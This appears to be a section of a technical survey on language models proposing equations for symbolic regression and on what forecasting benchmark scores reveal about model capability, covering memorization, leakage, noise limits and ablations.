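The same comparison would work on WhatIf-Bench. Researchers could have Claude write a formula for each task, run the formula as code on the future covariates and compare the output with Claude's forecast. If the formulas were accurate and agreed with the forecasts on Novel events, that would be good evidence that Claude forecasts by using a rule. Running an equation-discovery program on the same histories would show how much of each relationship any method could recover from the data.

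## Proposing equations and programs that a solver fits

A language model may propose a good rule but make mistakes when calculating with it, so researchers often leave the calculation to other software. The model writes the form of an equation or program, a numerical solver finds the constants that best fit the data, and the remaining error goes into the next prompt. Symbolic regression is the search for both the form and the constants of a formula.

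### A damped oscillation

Suppose a weight bounces on a spring while friction slows it, and a researcher measures its position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ at four moments. The model first proposes $a=p_1x+p_2v$, and the solver finds the best constants, $p_1=-4.21$ and $p_2=-1.79$. The model then proposes $a=p_1x+p_2v^3$, in which friction grows with the cube of the velocity. This equation fits exactly with $p_1=-4$ and $p_2=-0.5$.

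| Position | Velocity | Measured acceleration | Linear equation | Cubic equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −4.21 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.79 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | −4 | −3.57 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | −8 | −7.79 | −8 |

The mean squared error falls from 0.48 to 0. The choice of equation matters far more outside the measured range. At $x=0$ and $v=4$, the linear equation predicts an acceleration of −7.1 and the cubic one predicts −32.

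Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, turned this process into an automatic loop.

1. Give the language model a description of the problem and its variables, the code that scores equations, and two earlier equations.
2. Have it write four new equations as Python functions, with placeholders for the constants.
3. Fit the constants with a standard optimiser, and discard any function that crashes or takes too long.
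4. Store the equations that improve on the best so far, and draw the examples for the next prompt from the store.

The store consists of several separate groups, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Within a group, the program collects equations with the same score $s_i$ (the negative of the mean squared error) into clusters and picks a cluster with probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

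With $\tau=1$, the cubic equation above would have a 62% chance of being chosen and the linear one 38%. A smaller $\tau$ raises the better equation's chance. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

The team tested the loop on new problems, including two invented oscillators. One has the equation

$$\dot v=F\sin(\omega t)-\alpha v^3-\beta xv-\delta x\,e^{\gamma x}.$$

The table gives errors outside the range of the fitted data, as a fraction of the variance, so always predicting the mean would score 1. PySR evolves formulas by randomly changing and recombining them, and uDSR combines this kind of search with a neural network.

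| Problem | LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | LLM-SR with Mixtral | PySR | uDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.3106 | 0.0007 |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0291 | 0.0098 | 0.0015 |
| Bacterial growth | 0.0264 | 0.0037 | 1.0141 | 5.4584 |
| Aluminium under stress | 0.0516 | 0.0946 | 0.1304 | 0.1761 |

LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 iterations, while PySR and uDSR ran for more than 2 million. LLM-SR's lead was largest on bacterial growth, where it helps to know how bacteria usually respond to temperature and acidity. PySR and uDSR received no description of the problem. On the second oscillator, LLM-SR with Mixtral did worse than both.

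### Guarding against recalled formulas

LLM-SR reached a low error on textbook physics formulas in fewer than 20 iterations, probably because the language models had memorized the formulas. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark of 239 problems with two kinds of protection against memorization.

For 111 problems, they rearranged a known formula to solve for a different variable. For example, the formula for kinetic energy, $E=mv^2/2$, becomes $v=\sqrt{2E/m}$. They kept the rearranged formulas about as complex as the originals and dropped any that a language model could produce without data. The tested systems still found the rearranged formulas much harder than originals of the same complexity.

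The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, combine familiar terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might contain the usual $-kA$, where $A$ is a concentration, plus an unusual term such as $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$. GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether the resulting equation was new. A numerical solver confirmed that the equation had a solution, and two experts checked that it was plausible.

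GPT-4o also judged whether each system's answer had the right form, ignoring the constants. Its judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. By this measure, the best system, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, solved 31.5% of the rearranged formulas and about 13.5% of LSR-Synth. The paper's introduction gives 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but that figure covers only the 25 materials science problems. Language models given the description but no data solved at most 7.2% of the rearranged formulas and almost none of LSR-Synth, so the protection against simple recall seems to work.

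### The scores of 2026

Later systems fit the data much better with the same small language model. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose equations, diagnose missing terms, simplify and check. A controller chooses the next of these roles based on recent failures. With Llama 3.1 8B, A-SR averaged 48.3% accuracy over the four sciences in LSR-Synth, up from 25.8% for the best earlier system in the comparison. SR-Scientist, another rival system, has an agent analyse the data and test its own equations.

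Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *L2G-SR*, argue that numerical error can lead a search towards the wrong form. Near zero, $x-x^3/6$ almost equals $\sin x$, differing by only 0.0003 at $x=0.5$, although its form is different. $e^{1.05x}$ has the same form as $e^x$ but is 28% too high at $x=5$. The team trained a separate network on artificial formulas to estimate, from the data and a candidate formula, how many edits separate the candidate from the hidden true formula. Half of the search rounds revise a formula with a low error, and the other half revise one that the network estimates is few edits from the true formula.

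The table gives the percentage of problems on which at least 95% of the test predictions were within 1% of the true value. All four systems used Llama 3.1 8B.

| System | Rearranged formulas | Physics | Materials | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 34.2 | 6.8 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| SR-Scientist | 3.0 | 23.5 | 52.0 | 63.9 | 20.8 |
| A-SR | 40.5 | 27.3 | 84.0 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
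| L2G-SR | 43.5 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 85.1 | 68.1 |

Because the language model is the same in every row, the improvement comes from the software and prompts around it. The trained network accounts for only part of L2G-SR's lead. Replacing its estimates with ordinary validation error lowered accuracy on physics from 89.4% to 74.2%, still far above A-SR's 27.3%. The rest of the system fits constants, removes useless terms and has the language model analyze the errors before proposing a revision.

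These percentages measure numerical fit, which is easier to achieve than the right form. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) found that better numerical accuracy on LSR-Synth did not directly imply better recovery of the true equation. The edit distance between L2G-SR's final physics formulas and the true ones averaged 0.24 of the true formula's size, so some of its accurate formulas probably had the wrong form.

### Hiding the names

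In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much recall contributes to performance on well-known differential equations. They repeatedly gave Qwen3-32B its best equation so far and that equation's error, and the model proposed improvements. It exactly recovered 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench, a standard collection. When the researchers replaced every name with a label such as $x_0$ and removed all scientific terms, but kept the numbers in the data the same, it recovered only 2.

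Recall may not explain the whole drop, since names also give legitimate clues about which terms to expect. But a score on famous equations with their names attached is weak evidence of what a model can infer from the numbers.

LLM-ACES itself works without names and gives the language model a smaller task. The model chooses up to three sets of operators, such as sine and multiplication, and PySR searches for an equation within each set. The program then finds the starting conditions where the equations' predictions differ most and runs a new experiment there. In the spring example, the linear and cubic equations differ by 1.3 at $x=0$ and $v=1$ but by 25 at $v=4$, so a measurement at the higher speed would separate them better. A formula chooses these experiments, which is a task language models often failed at in the number and word games.

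The table gives the percentage of equations with the right form on ODEBench and on a second collection, ODEBase. None of the methods was given any names.

| Method | Chooses new experiments | ODEBench | ODEBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PySR | No | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| PySR with Bayesian optimisation | Yes | 62.3 | 65.0 |
| LLM-ACES with GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 70.8 | 66.1 |
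| LLM-ACES with Qwen3-32B | Yes | 69.2 | 69.5 |

Choosing new experiments made a far larger difference than adding a language model. In a further test on 30 systems, LLM-ACES recovered 26. It recovered 23 when a simple program that favours previously successful operators replaced the language model, and also 23 when it chose experiments at random. The researchers ran each system only once, so a difference of three could partly be chance.

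On ODEBench, the language model alone fitted the observed data much more closely than PySR did, with a median error of 0.00000002 against 0.003. From new starting conditions, its median error was 3.45, worse than predicting the mean. Its equations were about twice as long as the true ones, and equations that long can fit the data closely without capturing the rule that produced it.

### A fixed list of terms

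LSR-Synth protects against recall of whole equations, but the parts of those equations are mostly familiar. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a 129-problem version of the dataset to test whether a search with no access to meaning could still find the equations.

Their fixed list contains ten terms for each variable $v$:

$$v,\ v^2,\ v^3,\ \sin(av),\ \cos(av),\ e^{av},\ e^{-av},\ \log(|v|+a),\ \sqrt{|v|},\ |v|^a .$$

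The set of candidate terms also includes some products of two variables, for a total of 30 terms with two variables and 60 with three. The operators come from an earlier published system. The program starts with a weighted sum of the variables and tries adding each remaining term in turn, refitting all the constants each time. It keeps the term that lowers the error most and repeats this for up to five rounds. In the spring example, it would start with $x$ and $v$, add $v^3$ in the first round and reach an error of zero.

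This search solved 77.7% of the problems at the 1% tolerance, against 63.6% for SR-Scientist, which had the best published score of the language-model systems in the comparison. At the 0.1% tolerance, the fixed list solved 62.6% against 49.4%. It also found the right form more often (19.8% against 7.8%), although Yao and colleagues counted a form as right only if a language model judged it equivalent all ten times it was asked.

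To measure what a language model adds, they had a model propose 14 terms for each problem, plus products of these, and ran the same search on different lists of terms. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four runs. In the column for new ranges, a problem counts as solved only if the fit is almost perfect both inside and outside the range of the fitted data.

| Terms available to the search | 1% tolerance | New ranges too | Right form |
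|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
| Model's proposals, names visible | 49.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Model's proposals, names hidden | 41.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Fixed list and proposals, names visible | 77.3 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
| Fixed list and proposals, names hidden | 77.7 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Polynomials and proposals, names visible | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
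| Polynomials and proposals, names hidden | 49.8 | 11.8 | 5.0 |

Adding the model's proposals to the full fixed list barely changed the results. With names visible, the proposals alone succeeded 257 times over the four runs, and the fixed list alone had already succeeded in 254 of those cases. The combined search failed on the other three because the extra terms led it to make different choices early in the search.

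When the list contained only powers and products, the model's proposals more than doubled the score. The model was therefore proposing useful terms, but the full list already contained most of them. Names helped it choose better terms, which is evidence that it used scientific knowledge.

The result doesn't depend on one particular list. A shorter list without cosines or free exponents still solved 70.0%. A more thorough search, also without a language model, solved between 16 and 21 of 30 problems that an earlier run of the fixed list had failed to solve.

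Yao and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still tests whether a system can recover equations it has never seen, but that a high score alone can't show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge. They limit their findings to this dataset, these lists and these search budgets, and they don't claim that language models are unnecessary for symbolic regression. The published systems also searched in different ways and with different amounts of computation. One experiment removed the specific operators each equation needed, but it covered only 15 problems, and its effect at the 1% tolerance could be due to chance.

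L2G-SR's later results correspond to about 86% of LSR-Synth under nearly the same scoring, so a system with a language model now scores higher than the fixed list overall. L2G-SR does better on physics and materials, the two are about the same on biology, and the fixed list does better on chemistry, 91% to 85%. Testing whether L2G-SR needs its language model would require running its search with terms from the fixed list instead.

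### From equations to forecasts

A program can turn an equation for a rate of change into a forecast by running it forward in small steps. If the weight on the spring is at position 1 and at rest, its acceleration is −4, so after 0.1 seconds its velocity is about −0.4. LLM-ACES fitted equations to the first unit of time and forecast the next nine. Its median error on ODEBench was close to zero, compared with 1.43 for PySR without new experiments. These series come from exact equations without noise, so they are much easier to extrapolate than sales or electricity demand.

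*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar approach, IGSR, with neural networks on medical problems. GPT-4o proposes about five terms at a time, and least squares finds the weights. The program then measures how much the validation error would rise without each term and keeps the six most useful. It repeats this in a tree search that examines 30 equations and can branch from promising ones. The table gives squared errors on new data.

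| Problem | IGSR | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tumour, untreated | 0.00006 | 0.0013 | 0.0375 |
| Simulated tumour, chemotherapy | 0.0013 | 0.0069 | 0.179 |
| Simulated tumour, chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 0.0141 | 0.0130 | 0.366 |
| Patients' clearance of warfarin | 0.565 | 0.756 | 0.804 |

The tumour data come from equations of roughly the kind that IGSR searches for, which gives it an advantage. On the warfarin data, which come from real patients, IGSR was more accurate on average than both networks, though the difference from the recurrent network is within the uncertainty. Another system that uses a language model did slightly better than IGSR (0.497).

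The same loop can improve a whole forecasting program, scoring each version by its error on held-out past data. In 2025, a Google team had a language model write and repeatedly revise forecasting software for GIFT-Eval, while a tree search chose which version to develop next. Such a search adapts the program to the benchmark's datasets, so the program's score isn't directly comparable with a zero-shot foundation model's. Search budgets are also hard to compare. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers, which found that none of the eight about agents reported the cost of running the models.

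### Will agents replace foundation models?

In *Against Time Series Foundation Models* (March 2026), shako, who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, predicted that general agents would take over much of this work. shako expects agents to study each problem and then fit something close to a structural time-series model, which describes a series through explicit parts such as trend and seasonality.

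The main argument is that time series contain much less to learn than language or images do. On *fev-bench*, the best foundation models at the time reduced the error of the seasonal naive forecast by only 35% to 40%. shako also notes that a new Google model barely beat N-BEATS, a network that ran on a desktop computer in 2019, and that DLinear, little more than a linear model, once beat elaborate transformers. The DLinear evidence is weaker, because those transformers were not pretrained on many series. Later in the year, TimesFM-3 had a third less error than seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval, which fits shako's estimate.

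But if little remains to be learned from past values, an agent that fits a structural model would need to know something specific about the problem to have an advantage. TimesFM-3 forecast a sharp fall for a series that had levelled off. An agent that recognised saturating growth could avoid that mistake by fitting a curve with a ceiling. An agent could also find out that a shop will close on Friday or that a company has changed its prices.

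Tests of agents so far only partly support the prediction. In Tea Leaves, access to Python and the run's files added little to forecasting skill. MoiraiAgent writes code to edit a foundation model's forecast, which suggests that agents may end up using foundation models instead of replacing them. Foundation models also cost less than agents for large numbers of routine series. A structural model is cheap to run once an agent has built it, so an agent makes more sense where one model can serve for months or where a single forecast is very valuable.

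### Model, solver or search

When a combined system meets the definition of a symbolic reasoner, researchers can remove or replace its parts one at a time to see which one is responsible.

Removing the solver from LLM-SR increases its error the most. On the second oscillator, with GPT-3.5, the full system had an error of 0.0000002 inside the fitted range. The error rose to 0.378 when the language model had to write the constants itself, and to 0.101 without the loop that feeds earlier equations back to the model. On the hardest tumour problem, IGSR's error rose from 0.0008 to 0.626 without tree search, to 0.293 without the scores for individual terms, and to 4.85 without either. The 0.626 and 0.293 figures vary so much between runs that a few very poor runs probably account for most of the increase.

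Language models also seem poor at assembling an equation from the right parts. Yao and colleagues gave four models a fixed set of terms for ten problems and had them write the complete equation directly. Three models solved none of the problems, and the fourth solved one. A program searching over the same terms solved three to seven.

Replacing the language model usually worsens the results less, as the experiments with the fixed list and LLM-ACES show, but both involve only a few variables. The rule that gives 60 terms for three variables would give about 347,000 for 263 variables, and the search would have to refit the equation for each term in every round. A language model can use the variables' meanings to skip nearly all of these terms.

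Saveliev and colleagues wanted to predict where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses, using 263 features of the DNA and its surroundings. PySR didn't finish within three hours on a problem of this size. In a follow-up study of how strongly the enzyme pauses, IGSR's language model proposed a term for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA, and least squares gave it a negative weight. From this the researchers hypothesized that methylation suppresses pausing, which biologists had not established. To test the hypothesis, they treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes the marks, and pauses became more frequent and stronger.

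## What forecasting scores show about a model's capability

When a language model writes the forecast numbers itself, its score is harder to interpret than a score in symbolic regression. In symbolic regression, researchers can replace the language model and see whether the score changes, but this kind of forecaster has no separate parts to replace. Its score also depends on how predictable the series is, whether the model saw it in training, and how the researchers asked for the forecast.

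### The limit set by noise

Consider the series

$$x_t=0.9\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast $h$ steps ahead is $0.9^h x_t$. Noise alone gives it a mean squared error of $(1-0.9^{2h})/0.19$, while that of the last-value forecast is $2(1-0.9^h)/0.19$. The ratio of their root-mean-square errors is therefore

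$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.9^h}{2}}.$$

| Steps ahead | Error, last value | Error, mean of the series | Error, best possible | Largest possible gain over last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 1.85 | 10.8% |
| 20 | 3.04 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 25.1% |

Perfect knowledge of the rule reduces the error by only 2.5% one step ahead. At 20 steps the reduction is ten times larger, but it requires almost no knowledge of the rule, since always forecasting the mean reduces the error by 24.6%.

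*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) states that if the history carries little information about a future value, no forecaster can have a much lower expected log loss than one that ignores the history. For this series, the history carries $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.9^{2h})$ bits of information about the value $h$ steps ahead, which is 1.2 bits at one step and 0.01 bits at 20.

A MASE above 1 can therefore be close to the best possible. One process in *Foundation or Formula?* has the same form with a weight of 0.7. An ARIMA model with the correct form, which had to estimate only the constants from 24 values, had a MASE of 1.351 over 12 steps. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.417, less than 5% higher.

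For real series, nobody knows the rule that generates the data, so researchers must estimate the limit on forecast accuracy. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of brain cells, estimates it for 27,212 neurons by checking how well two halves of each recording agree. Its best model reached a median of 73.6% of the limit. The paper attributes the rest to irreducible noise, but the limit already allows for noise, so the gap more likely reflects signal that the model missed or errors in the estimate. GIFT-Eval compares forecasters only with a baseline and with each other, so its scores don't show how much forecasts could still improve.

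### Series from the training data

A model can appear to beat the noise limit by reproducing answers from its training data. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the values of a financial series on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. They dated the end of the model's training data to 2021. The table gives the average relative error.

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Last value, 2022 |
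|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ share index | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World share index | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Netflix shares | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |
| Dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| Dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |

GPT-4's forecasts for 2022 were worse than repeating the previous day's value on all five series. Forecasting alone could not predict a share index to within 0.07% day after day, so GPT-4 was almost certainly recalling the 2020 values.

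Nobody had updated GPT-4's weights on these series for the test, so the 2020 results would meet the usual condition for a zero-shot forecast. In *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, an audit framework from September 2026, Kong and colleagues argue that this condition does not specify what evidence a system can draw on. They distinguish three sources: a language model's general training, training on time series, and examples the system retrieves while forecasting. Researchers should name the source and disclose how the numbers entered the model, what kind of forecast they scored, what else the model received and how much computation it used.

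Kong and colleagues also propose separate leaderboards for systems with different access to evidence, and ablations that remove one source at a time. They don't measure leakage in any benchmark, but *Foundation or Formula?* cites an audit by Meyer and colleagues that measured it for time-series foundation models. Of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models, about 6% were absent from every model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

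Leakage is harder to find in time series than in text. *It's TIME* (2026) points out that numbers have no recognisable wording to search for, and that the same data circulate under different names and in different versions. Even series from separate periods can share information.

A model may recognise data it saw in training even when the dates are hidden. In *MemTrial* (2026), language models divided money among asset classes. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points a month afterwards. The model may have recognised the earlier data, although a change in the markets could also explain some of the difference.

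*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes measuring the effect of memory instead of trying to block it. In a separate query, the researcher asks the model which way the variable moved and records the probability the model assigns to its answer. A regression then tests whether the model's forecasts are more informative where this probability is high. If they are, some of their accuracy probably comes from recall.

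The cleanest check for memorization uses outcomes that didn't exist during training. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts of economic indicators before their official release, so a model can't have seen the answer in training or find it through a web search. Simulated series are also new, but a model may have trained on others of the same type. TimesFM-3 trained partly on artificial series, so the simulated series in *Foundation or Formula?* rule out only that the model had seen those particular values.

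The same study tested TimesFM-3 on 101 macroeconomic series observed after its documented training data. The model's performance showed no statistically significant difference from that of classical methods, a weaker result than its rank on public benchmarks suggests. Either leakage improves its scores on those benchmarks or macroeconomic series leave little room for improvement.

### Reasoning effort and written reasoning

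The same model can get very different scores on the same questions. *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,125 time series problems, tested GPT-5 mini at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 54.1% overall and from 36.3% to 69.0% on questions about whether one series causes another. Input format also mattered, as three OpenAI models solved partly different problems when given digits than when given plots, but they gained little from receiving both.

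*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning improves forecasts. Each model made forecasts once directly and once after a step-by-step analysis of trends, seasonality and related series. The table gives MASE for two Gemini models, with Chronos-2 for comparison.

| Dataset | Gemini 3 Pro, direct | Gemini 3 Pro, with analysis | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with analysis | Chronos-2 |
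|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.037 | 0.834 | 1.114 | 1.304 | 0.684 |
| Electricity use | 1.180 | 1.070 | 1.544 | 2.853 | 1.177 |
| Car parts | 0.821 | 0.672 | 0.777 | 0.494 | 0.425 |
| Web traffic | 0.851 | 0.775 | 0.934 | 1.538 | 0.679 |
| Road traffic | 0.831 | 1.077 | 0.998 | 1.885 | 0.664 |

The analysis helped Gemini 3 Pro on six of the ten datasets but worsened its forecasts of road traffic, taxi trips and Amazon's share price. On taxi trips, its direct forecast had a MASE of 0.677, better than Chronos-2's 0.790, but its forecast after the analysis had a MASE of 1.147. Ahamed and colleagues attribute such failures to "narrative bias", in which a model invents a cause for random movement and forecasts accordingly. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models kept their default settings and may have reasoned internally before giving a direct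 forecast.

Gemini 3 Pro gave every analysis four grades from 1 to 5, and models with higher grades tended to have lower forecast errors. This doesn't establish that better reasoning produces better forecasts, because one of the grades is for the correctness of the forecast itself, and a stronger model may be better at both reasoning and forecasting without one causing the other.

The grade for whether the numbers follow from the analysis is a poor guide to accuracy, because a forecast can follow from a mistaken analysis. Gemini 3 Pro received an average grade of 4.87 on taxi trips, where its analysis raised the error by 69%. On solar power, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.36 against Gemini 3 Pro's 4.88, yet had a slightly lower error (0.814 against 0.834).

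The paper also reports that supplying its own reference analyses raised the average rate of beating the seasonal naive forecast from about 40% to 57%. Those analyses drew on events from the forecast period, and the system selected among drafts partly by their error against the true values. One analysis lowers a share price forecast because of the bombing of the US Senate in November 1983. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls this problem feature leakage, because the input contains information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. It calls the problem parametric leakage when the answers are in the training data.

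Ahamed and colleagues deliberately used future events to create a reference analysis, but withheld those events from the models they tested. They kept only the 5,379 of 9,819 windows where the reference analysis beat the seasonal naive forecast, so their results may not hold for ordinary windows.

Researchers can test whether reasoning affects a forecast by altering the reasoning. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) did this with Time-R1, a language model trained to reason before it forecasts. Replacing the reasoning with text written for a different series, or reversing its main conclusions, raised the error on all three datasets. The forecast therefore depends on the text, but misleading text could harm even a forecaster that gains nothing from good reasoning. A version trained to answer without reasoning also did worse, which is better evidence that the reasoning helped.

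### Describing a series and forecasting it

*Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (Merrill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell what had produced a series. GPT-4 invented thousands of scenarios and wrote code to generate a series for each. A model then received only the values and chose among four descriptions. GPT-4 was right 33.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and giving it a plot made little difference. People with data science expertise, who saw a line graph without axis labels, were right 66.1% of the time, so the series contained enough information for a much better result.

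Merrill and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how a series would differ if its scenario changed. It answered 92.3% of these questions correctly with the series and 92.6% without it, so the questions didn't test its ability to read a series. On harder questions about two series, GPT-4 scored 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without them, while people scored 67.0%. When the team added wrong answers that closely resembled the right ones but had different numbers, GPT-4's score fell to 28.4% and people's fell to 61.7%.

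Later models do better, though unevenly. On TSRBench, GPT-5 scored 55.6% overall with digits and plots, at low reasoning effort.

| Task | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Infer the event that explains a change | 93.3% |
| Recognise a pattern | 84.9% |
| Predict a future event | 78.1% |
| Calculate a quantity | 72.0% |
| Identify what produced a series | 38.9% |
| Choose the right numerical forecast | 37.8% |

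Qwen3-8B scored 46.7% on the forecasting questions, ahead of GPT-5 and a Qwen3 model about 30 times its size. The questions are multiple choice, so GPT-5 can't have lost points by writing too many values. Across language models given numbers as digits, model size had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reasoning scores and −0.24 with prediction scores.

Yu and colleagues conclude that understanding a series and forecasting it are largely separate abilities. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Most models scored between 20% and 40% on the forecasting questions, so chance can easily change their ranking. The prediction category also includes event prediction, at which GPT-5 did well.

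TimeSeriesExam separates models less clearly. Chen and colleagues list scores of 73% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78.0% for GPT-oss-120B with Python. The last is close to TeeMoE's 78.6%, though the studies didn't all use the same questions. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 78% of anomaly questions correctly but only 54% of causality questions.

*TimeSage-MT* (2026) tests longer analyses, in which a model answers a series of requests about the data. Models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, scored between 35 and 41 out of 100 overall. They scored 72 to 79 for the correctness of their code but only 15 to 18 for numerical accuracy, so a model can write sound code for an analysis and still report the wrong numbers.

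GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its TSRBench result probably understates what newer models can do. In October 2026, *Twice Upon a Time* (2026) still used GPT-5's score from the benchmark paper as a reference.

### Poor forecasts and the absence of reasoning

A poor forecast is weak evidence that a model can't reason about numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on long windows from GIFT-Eval-CTX, which excludes the windows that foundation models forecast best. But it had the highest average score on WhatIf-Bench, which is noise-free. Its ability to reason was the same in both tests, so the difference in results must come partly from the tasks and prompts.

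To show that a model can't do the reasoning needed to find a certain kind of rule, a researcher would need series with little noise and enough data to determine the rule. A person or another program should be able to find the rule from the same data, as the human participants in Merrill and colleagues' study did with descriptions. The model should fail in several input formats and at high reasoning effort.

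The researcher should also let the model write the rule as a program. If the program is right and the written forecast is wrong, the model found the rule but made a mistake in calculating or writing out the forecast. If the program is wrong too, the model probably can't infer that kind of rule, though it may still infer others.

### Good forecasts and an understanding of the process

Some error measures give good scores to forecasts that contain no information. *Foundation or Formula?* simulates an item that sells in about 30% of periods. A forecast of zero sales in every period had a MASE of 0.668 to 0.718, depending on the length of the history, and TimesFM-3 had 0.683 to 0.780. The zero forecast scored better, although a shop that relied on it would never order any stock. MASE uses absolute errors, so the median forecast scores best, and the median here is usually zero.

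Other good scores have explanations that don't involve understanding either, and each needs its own control.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model recalls the values | Use simulated series or outcomes from after training |
| The model recognises a famous sequence or formula | Use new rules and neutral names |
| A trivial forecast scores well | Include the mean, the last value and zero as baselines |
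| The model copies an earlier pattern | Compare it with context parroting, and test conditions outside the history |
| The prompt gives away the answer | Remove the series and keep the text |
| Other software does the work | Replace the language model, as with the fixed list of equation terms |

A model that passes these controls may still not be using the rule. Suppose the latest value in the series with a weight of 0.9 is 10, more than four standard deviations above the mean. The rule gives forecasts of 9 for the next step and 5.9 for five steps ahead. Repeating the last value gives 10 for both, and forecasting the mean gives 0 for both. Ordinary test windows rarely contain such extreme values, so they separate these methods much less clearly.

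A linear model with an estimated weight of 0.9 would also pass this test, although it contains no information about what produces the series. To show that a forecaster understands the process, researchers have to change the process and describe the change without giving its numerical effect. Suppose a repair to the system that generates the series halves the weight to 0.45. After a value of 10, the right forecasts one and five steps ahead are 4.5 and 0.2, but a model fitted to the old data still forecasts 9 and 5.9. The Tea Leaves experiment with a code change partway through training tested forecasters in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed, but only for one type of change.
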